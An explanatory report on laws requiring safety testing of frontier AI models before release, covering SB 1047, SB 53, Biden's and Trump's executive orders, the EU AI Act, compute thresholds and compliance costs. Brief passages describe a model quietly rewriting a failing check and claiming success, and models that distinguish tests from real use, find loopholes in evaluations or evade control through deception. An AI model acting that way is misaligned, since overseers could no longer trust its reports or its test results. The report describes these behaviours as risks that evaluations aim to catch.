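# Mandatory safety evaluations before release for the largest AI models: what "light-touch" regulation requires and whether it works

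## What pre-deployment safety evaluations are and how they became a legal duty

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a structured test that a developer or an outside body runs on an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release. It checks whether the model has dangerous abilities, tends to behave dangerously or has weak protections against misuse. The companies that build the largest models began promising such tests in 2023. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have since made parts of that promise a legal duty for only a few firms. Supporters present the duty as a "light-touch" alternative to licensing, which bars a company from releasing a model until an authority approves it. In its lightest form, the duty requires a company to test its own model by its own methods and disclose what it found, but leaves the decision to release with the company.

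### From training to release

The largest AI models are general-purpose, so a single model can draft a letter, answer chemistry questions and repair software. Lawmakers focus on *frontier models*, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though each law defines them differently. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. This cost largely explains why so few companies do it.

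Developers first gather an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pre-training, they use these examples to train a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. When the network makes mistakes on the examples, a training algorithm adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. The *training run* consists of pre-training and, where a law counts it, post-training. Lawmakers measure its size in floating-point operations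 (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication.

To turn a trained model into a product, the developer combines it with other software, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. The developer can then keep the model's weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

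Developers test models during much of this sequence. In post-training, they typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. The evaluations that matter most for the law come later, when a candidate for release exists, and the term "pre-deployment" describes their timing only loosely. A company can let its own staff use a model (*internal deployment*) before any customer does, so a test done before public release may still come after the first real use. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, so the version people use may not be the one that testers examined. Testing before release matters even more for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

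### What the tests measure

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when its testers try to get the most out of it. As a harmless example, testers might plant a bug in a small calendar program and count how often the model finds it. They may give the model tools, better instructions or twenty attempts instead of one. This effort is called *elicitation*, and the result depends heavily on it. A model that fails when given a single request and no tools may succeed with a debugger and more time.

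A *behaviour evaluation* tests what a model tends to do. Testers might ask a model to make the same calendar program pass a list of automatic checks, one of which contains an error that makes it impossible to pass honestly. The model may report the faulty check, or it may quietly rewrite the check and claim success. Equally able models can respond in either way.

In a *safeguard test*, people try to get prohibited help from a model despite its protections. A harmless example would be forbidding a model to reveal a cake recipe and then trying to coax it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, although such attacks have become harder.

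Many official documents use an older term, red-teaming, that overlaps with all of these. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Dedicated teams usually do this work, using an adversary's methods.

A release decision normally rests on several results. In 2025, after capability evaluations, multiple developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, so the case for release depended on how well those safeguards would work.

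Developers record all this in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* sets out in advance which dangers the company tests for, what results count as serious and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A *system card* reports the evaluation results for a particular model. To check whether a company followed its framework, an outsider has to compare it with the system card.

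### The dangers, and why developers do the testing

The various rules address much the same dangers. Biden's order covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception. The definition was based on a model's underlying abilities, so a model could meet it even if its developer had added safeguards. California's legislators later used nearly the same list. Lawmakers often call harm on this scale *catastrophic risk*, which California's law defines by the number of casualties or the amount of damage.

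The evidence for these dangers is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. For biological and chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it is hard to judge how much the need for materials still limits attackers. Current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, according to the report, which drew on evidence published before December 2025. It also says that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which is relevant to every kind of test described above.

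Legislators require developers to run safety evaluations themselves because nobody else has the model before release. A university or government agency can examine it only if the company gives access, and outsiders know little even about how companies conduct their own tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including pre-deployment testing. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but without a duty to disclose, a government learns what a model can do at about the same time as everyone else.

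A second reason for a testing duty concerns evidence more than access. A government that regulates early may impose useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof of harm may act too late. A testing duty is a modest compromise because it produces evidence about a model while there is still time to use it. Its obvious weakness is that the company running the test also profits from the release. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues recommended, under the motto "trust but verify", that companies publish more about their systems and that policymakers support independent evaluation and protect whistleblowers.

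### From promise to statute

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), lists the subjects that needed significant attention: weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use and control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The companies also agreed to publish a report on their safety evaluations for each significant new public release, which is in substance a system card.

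Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text described safety evaluation as still an open area of scientific inquiry. The commitments were meant to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on 12 September. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

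That action came on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, issued guidance on testing, a company had to report any relevant tests it had conducted. The reporting provision did not make release conditional on a good result.

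The order also set a computing threshold that later lawmakers copied. Until the department set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 1047 proposed the same 10^26 threshold in February 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's office estimated in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that such a model would cost over $100 million to train and be substantially more powerful than any then in existence, which would mean the general threshold initially covered no existing model.

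Meanwhile, the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, with 16 signatories from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went beyond the promises of 2023 by tying test results to consequences. Each company was to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. But the companies wrote their own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and the text contained no penalty for breaking the commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)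 shows that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). According to CIO Dive, Trump called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. The only federal reporting duty of its kind had lasted less than fifteen months, which showed how easily a new president can undo a duty that rests on an executive order.

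Legislatures passed more durable rules. The European Union had by then adopted its AI Act, which includes duties for general-purpose models. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which became the report by Bommasani and colleagues. A year later the legislature passed SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. Careful testing takes time, and while it remains voluntary, a company that keeps its promise can lose ground to one that does not. New York and Illinois followed with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington.

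The federal government took up the subject again in 2026, after models appeared that could find security flaws very quickly. Anthropic withheld one of them, Mythos, from public use over safety concerns. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that by May the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that under a voluntary scheme, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the danger.

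### The position in December 2026

The duties in the EU and California are now in force, while the US federal government still relies largely on agreements. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is nonbinding, but on 3 December company leaders and the administration's AI task force agreed on its first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These arrangements may not be entirely voluntary in practice.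 The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, regard its current approach as de facto licensing. Three proposals before Congress would create a federal evaluation regime by statute, and none would override stronger state laws.

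## What makes an evaluation mandate "light touch", in its rules and in its cost

Laws that require safety evaluations can differ greatly in how much they burden developers. One law might let a company release its model the same day it submits its results, while another makes it wait until an official has read them. The burden depends mostly on five choices: how many firms the law binds, who designs the tests, who runs them, whether a bad result bars release, and what liability follows a failure. Legislators can set each of these separately. A law that covers only five companies and lets them design their own tests can still be a heavy burden if a court may later award damages for a wrong decision. The burden can be light even when a law covers a thousand companies, if each only has to submit a form.

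The reporting rule planned under President Biden's executive order was light-touch in almost every respect. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department proposed that companies email it each quarter about very large training runs planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions, including any about red-team results. Companies would choose their own tests, and the rule would give the department no power to stop a release.

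A proposed ballot initiative in California, which the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, is near the strict end of the range. Seven commissioners would certify each company's protection plan every year and could, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a system's capabilities. Fines could reach 20% of a company's revenue in the state, and some wilful violations would be felonies.

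"Light touch" is a political label with no legal definition, so readers have to judge how light a bill is from its provisions. California's SB 1047, the bill that made the phrase familiar, defines fifteen terms, but "light touch" is not one of them. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told a town hall in 2024, "I want this to be light touch", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. At that point, the bill still required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, to a new state division that it would create. Wiener had removed both features by the time the bill passed in August, but he described it the same way. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, quotes him calling it "a light touch, commonsense measure". Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the same text a month later, wrote of its "stringent standards".

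### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but it could adjust the dollar thresholds only for inflation.

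The duties concerned what the bill called "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other comparably serious harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

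Some duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's version of a safety framework. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, explain when the company would shut a model down, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether staff had followed it. The company would publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request.

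The bill next required the developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prescribed no particular test or passing score. But its duties applied before any use beyond training and evaluation, so a company had to test a model before its own staff could use it for other work.

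Beyond requiring tests, SB 1047 prohibited a developer from using or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The company judged that risk itself, without an official's prior approval, and had up to 30 days after release to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. If the Attorney General later sued, a court would decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. It could consider the quality of the protocol, whether the company had followed it, how rigorously the company had investigated the risk, and how its protocol compared with those of rivals building similar models. That comparison would make a careless company stand out among careful rivals, but it would make poor testing look normal if every company tested poorly.

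From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions, as well as damages and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap.

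Measured against the five choices, the bill was light in its coverage and let developers design and run the tests. Its rules barring release and its liability provisions were considerably heavier. Most of the argument in 2024 was about those heavier parts, even when speakers talked about testing.

### Wiener's case and the objections

Wiener began his defence of the bill by saying how few companies it would reach. At the same town hall, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said "an extraordinarily small number of companies" would test for a narrow set of extreme risks. Companies that found such a risk would add safeguards in proportion to it, and the rest would have little more to do. Kagan also argued that simply punishing misuse would not be enough, because terrorism is already illegal and one more offence would not deter a group planning mass murder.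 Wiener said he had refused when advocacy groups urged him to require a licence for training large models, because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with him. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), their analysis of the bill's June version, called the requirements "not onerous" and pointed out that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

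Wiener was right that SB 1047 codified existing commitments to test, but his claim was weaker on the consequences. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk. SB 1047 replaced that threshold with "unreasonable risk", which a judge would interpret, and a company that breached it could owe damages.

Business groups focused on this liability. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) presented an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which predicted that uncertainty about liability, for start-ups and established firms alike, would cause substantial portions of California's AI-related industries to close or leave the state. The study counted some 5,605 Californian companies in AI, data, engineering and software. That September, the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies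 nationwide exceeded its reporting thresholds, one of which was the same 10^26 operations. Almost none of the 5,605 would therefore have had duties under the bill as developers. Losses on the predicted scale would have needed some indirect cause, such as large developers withholding models that smaller firms build on.

Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of SB-1047 feared it would stifle start-ups and open-source developers, concentrate power in a few rich companies and let China take the lead. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told the magazine that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but "SB-1047 is not one of them". Open-weight models were the hardest case, because anyone can remove the safeguards once the developer has published the weights. Critics asked whether the developer would be responsible for what others did with the model, and how it could shut down copies it did not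 hold.

Wiener amended the bill several times in response. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the last large set on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor. On liability, the most important change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Developers would no longer have to give assurance that their models posed no unreasonable risk, and would instead be judged on their conduct, by the most common standard in American injury law. Californians already owe one another ordinary care, so a company whose carelessness helped cause a catastrophe could have been sued without SB 1047. The bill added a list of specific precautions and allowed a public official to go to court over an imminent threat, before anyone was hurt.

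Other amendments dealt with modified versions. A company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would never count as a developer, and no agency could lower that figure. The original developer would be responsible for harm from a modified model only if its own work had caused or materially enabled that harm, so it had a defence if the attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The drafting remained untidy, because the final definition of a "covered model derivative", read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That would leave out the cheap modifications that worry safety researchers most.

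The final text made clear that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. This addressed the fear that every downloaded model would need a kill switch. Open-weight developers still faced a burden, because the testing procedure had to cover the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can respond to a worrying capability evaluation with better filters, but users can delete the filters on a model they download, so an open-weight developer would have needed stronger evidence that the underlying model was safe. The real disagreement, which no amendment could settle, was whether this was unfair to open-weight developers or simply an accurate reflection of the risk.

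The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, allows a comparison with the text that passed.

| | March 2024 version | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing |
| Safety claim before training | Developer decides whether it can rule out hazardous capabilities and certifies this under penalty of perjury | No certificate; developer writes and publishes a safety protocol |
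| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a new nine-member board |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

Most of these changes made the bill lighter, but the annual audit and a new duty to publish protocols and audit reports made it heavier. Wiener added the publication duty when he removed the division that would have received those documents in private. With no regulator to read them, the bill had to rely more on auditors and the public. Legislators who remove a government office to make a mandate lighter may have to assign some of its work to others.

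### The veto and the turn to disclosure

The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public a "false sense of security", when smaller and more specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company deployed its system in a risky setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not mention liability or open-weight models, the subjects of the industry's main complaints.

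Newsom had a point about small models. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million floor would have kept a cheap and dangerous model outside the law until the legislature acted again. His argument about settings is less convincing for the harms the bill addressed. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can do so in an ordinary chat window. The bill also placed its duties on the company that trained the model, not on a shop that used it to answer customers. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes the protocol well but leaves out the bar on release.

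The governor was open to a mandate. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He asked for a scheme based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's group of experts delivered in June 2025, moved the debate from forbidding dangerous releases to revealing how companies make release decisions. It gave advice on disclosure, independent evaluation and whistleblowers, and recommended a system for reporting harmful events after release and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It also discussed how to choose which companies a law should bind, which partly answered Newsom's complaint about size.

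Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to show that a developer took an unreasonable risk, on a subject where experts disagree about what the tests prove. Under a disclosure law, a judge can decide from documents whether the company published what it had to, told the truth and did what it had promised. However, a company can honestly disclose a poor test and release the model without breaking the law.

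SB 53, which Wiener introduced in the next session, followed the report's direction. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it dropped SB 1047's safety procedures before training, annual audits, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shutdown capability, and penalties based on computing costs. It also dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an August analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, still described yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before passage. The law therefore followed the report's advice on disclosure more fully than its advice on checking.

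Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office praised the law's "commonsense guardrails", close to the words Wiener had used for the vetoed bill. CSIS, a Washington research institute, finds signs in *Toward a Federal Framework* of an emerging consensus on this approach, which requires developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

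### What the duty costs

Supporters of a light-touch mandate say it is cheap, and opponents say the cost will drive companies away. Comparing these claims requires separating what the government spends, what companies spend on paperwork, and what they spend on the tests themselves. Official figures from Sacramento and Washington cover the first two.

For SB 53, California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and said it would need new funding to do so. This estimate was for the version of the bill that still included audits. The money would cover some outside consultants and eight staff, several of them legal secretaries and IT workers, which is too few people to examine much of what the companies send in. The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the proposed AI Safety Commission would cost tens of millions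 of dollars a year, mostly for technical experts, investigations and the review of companies' plans, with fees on the companies covering it. Moving from receiving companies' documents to certifying the companies would therefore multiply public spending perhaps tenfold or more. Both sums are small compared with the cost of training a single frontier model.

The most relevant official estimate of companies' paperwork is for Biden's reporting rule, which the Commerce Department estimated would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) calculates that if 15 companies shared that total equally, each would need 333 hours, or about two months of one employee's time. Three industry groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500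 a year for each company. Even the top of that range is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the frontier-model rule, their first-year estimates were 1,140, 380 and 280 hours. The highest is more than three times the official figure and the lowest is below it, so these results do not support his conclusion that officials systematically underestimate the burden. The chatbots had no record of actual compliance to work from, and Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic". His more useful evidence is a 2018 federal review of 200 official paperwork estimates, which found large errors in both directions. He notes that the EU and the United Kingdom have also produced cost estimates.

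His larger figures, which run to billions of dollars, concern California's privacy rules, and they show how much a rule's total cost depends on the number of firms it covers. The state's economists put the first-year cost of a privacy risk assessment at $6,768 for each business, which comes to $354 million for as many as 52,326 businesses. If a mandate covered only 15 frontier developers and each spent $815,500 on reporting, the total would be about $12 million, even though each developer would pay more than a hundred times as much as a business under the privacy rule.

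None of these figures includes the testing itself, which needs skilled people and a lot of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer employs 20 evaluators at $500,000 a year each, including benefits and overheads, and spends another $5 million on their computing. The total of $15 million a year is 3% of the cost of a $500 million training run, or less per model if the company trains several in the year. For a company whose only model cost $100 million, just enough to reach SB 1047's threshold, the same team would cost 15% as much as the training run. Because evaluation is largely a fixed cost, it is proportionally highest for the smallest company a law covers. This gives some support to the worry that mandates favour the largest developers, though only among companies that can already spend $100 million or more on computing.

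The mandate would not add the full $15 million, because the leading developers test their models anyway. It would add only the cost of any testing the law requires beyond what they would do voluntarily. This was a problem for both sides of the SB 1047 dispute. The bill's supporters liked to point out that companies already did everything in it. If so, complying would have been cheap, but the bill's main effect would have been to prevent companies from stopping. A company that opposed the bill after publicly promising the same tests would have had difficulty arguing that they were ruinously expensive.

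Liability could easily cost more than testing. Under SB 1047, the maximum first penalty on the $500 million model would have been $50 million, more than three years of the hypothetical evaluation budget, not counting any damages. The strongest part of the business groups' case is that a small chance of an unlimited award is harder to budget for than evaluators are. The same uncertainty would also have given companies a financial reason to test thoroughly.

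Delay can cost more than the evaluation itself. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year. A three-day delay then puts about $16 million of revenue at risk, more than the whole evaluation budget, and a four-week delay about $150 million. These are upper limits, because some customers will wait. If all of them wait, the company mainly loses the use of its money for a while. At 10% a year, having $500 million tied up in an unreleased model costs about $1 million a week. The actual loss depends on whether competitors release something better in the meantime. A mandate that binds every leading developer reduces that risk among them, but not the risk from developers it doesn't cover, which is why opponents of SB 1047 kept bringing up China.

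Neither SB 1047 nor the federal reporting rule set a waiting period, so a developer could test during the last stages of training and release on schedule if the results were good. Serious delay would come only after a bad result, if the company had to strengthen its safeguards or retrain the model. SB 1047 would have barred release until the risk was no longer unreasonable, whereas a disclosure law lets the developer publish the result and release the model anyway. The bar on release is therefore the provision most likely to cost a developer serious money, and the only one that forces it to act on a bad result.

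## Deciding which models are covered, and at what point

A mandate applies only to developers whose models it covers, so the definition of a covered model can matter as much as the duties. Most legislators have relied on a *compute threshold*, a set amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. They would rather identify dangerous models directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. Developers do plan the size of a training run months ahead, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says this is why governments use computation as a stand-in for ability and risk.

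### Estimating the size of a training run

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the network's weights, and the tokens are the word fragments that software splits the training text into. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only these *active* parameters count.

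Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the run uses 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10^26. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million, and a company with 50,000 such chips would finish in roughly 58 days. Training on one trillion more tokens would put the model over the 10^26 threshold.

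The formula leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the extra work of relating distant passages in long documents. It also leaves out most of the computing for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many practice attempts. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the model above wrote ten trillion tokens of practice attempts, it would use another 10^25 FLOP before any training on them. Whether that counts depends on the law. California's SB 53 includes the computing a developer uses to modify or fine-tune a model, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

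A developer can add up its training compute from its own records, but outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of models, calculates this from published details where it can and otherwise infers it from the hardware, the length of the run or the model's test scores. It regards its most confident figures as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, an estimate of 10^26 could mean a true figure anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26. A regulator with access to a company's records can therefore apply a compute threshold quite easily, but a journalist or a rival often can't tell whether a model near the threshold is over it.

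### The triggers compared

Lawmakers have used or proposed five main triggers, sometimes in combination.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Most leading general-purpose models since GPT-4 | Smaller models with dangerous abilities, unless the Commission designates them | Easy from company records, hard from outside |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and other US measures) | Only the largest training runs | Capable models that needed somewhat less computation | The same |
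| Training cost (SB 1047, together with compute) | Expensive training runs | Dangerous models that have become cheap to train | Requires an agreed price for computing |
| Company revenue (SB 53's heavier duties) | Large, established firms | Well-funded start-ups with few sales | Easy from audited accounts |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Dangerous models that their developers tested poorly | Hard, because experts lack agreed tests |

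In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, the AI Act's term for the most serious dangers of general-purpose models. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer can then contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported. CSIS notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models directly.

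California's compute threshold is ten times higher and is combined with a revenue test. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The most demanding duties fall only on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe the aim as tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A start-up above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has only the lighter duties, and a company below the compute threshold has none, whatever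 its revenue.

Training cost changes with market prices, though it sounds like a more intuitive measure than FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example costs $139 million and would have met SB 1047's $100 million condition. At $1.40, the same run costs $97 million, and the model would not have been covered. Because the bill used average cloud prices, a private discount would not have exempted a model, but a general fall in prices could have.

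Measured capability is the trigger most closely tied to the danger. But a developer has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it, and a weak test that does little to draw out the model's capabilities could keep a dangerous model outside the law. The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark to select models, but legislators who want a public and binding test have little to copy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a framework for federal regulation, objects that even cyber, biological and chemical capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. The framework would leave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, to develop those methods later with the companies it evaluates.

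Any numerical threshold will become outdated, so it also matters who can change it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common solution, in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency issues a more technical one that it can update. Proposals before Congress differ on whether an agency could change a threshold alone. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, as Biometric Update reported. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and expenditure by rule, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A power to raise thresholds keeps the number of regulated firms small, but it can't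 be used to cover a model below the threshold that turns out to be dangerous.

### How many models and companies are over the lines

Epoch AI's list of named models released up to mid-2025 contains 33 models from 12 developers that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that the group could not confidently rule out. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

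The numbers have almost certainly risen since. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI computing, assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (90% interval 12 to 38). When they applied the same method to 2020 to 2023, the actual counts fell within its intervals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar median of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios.

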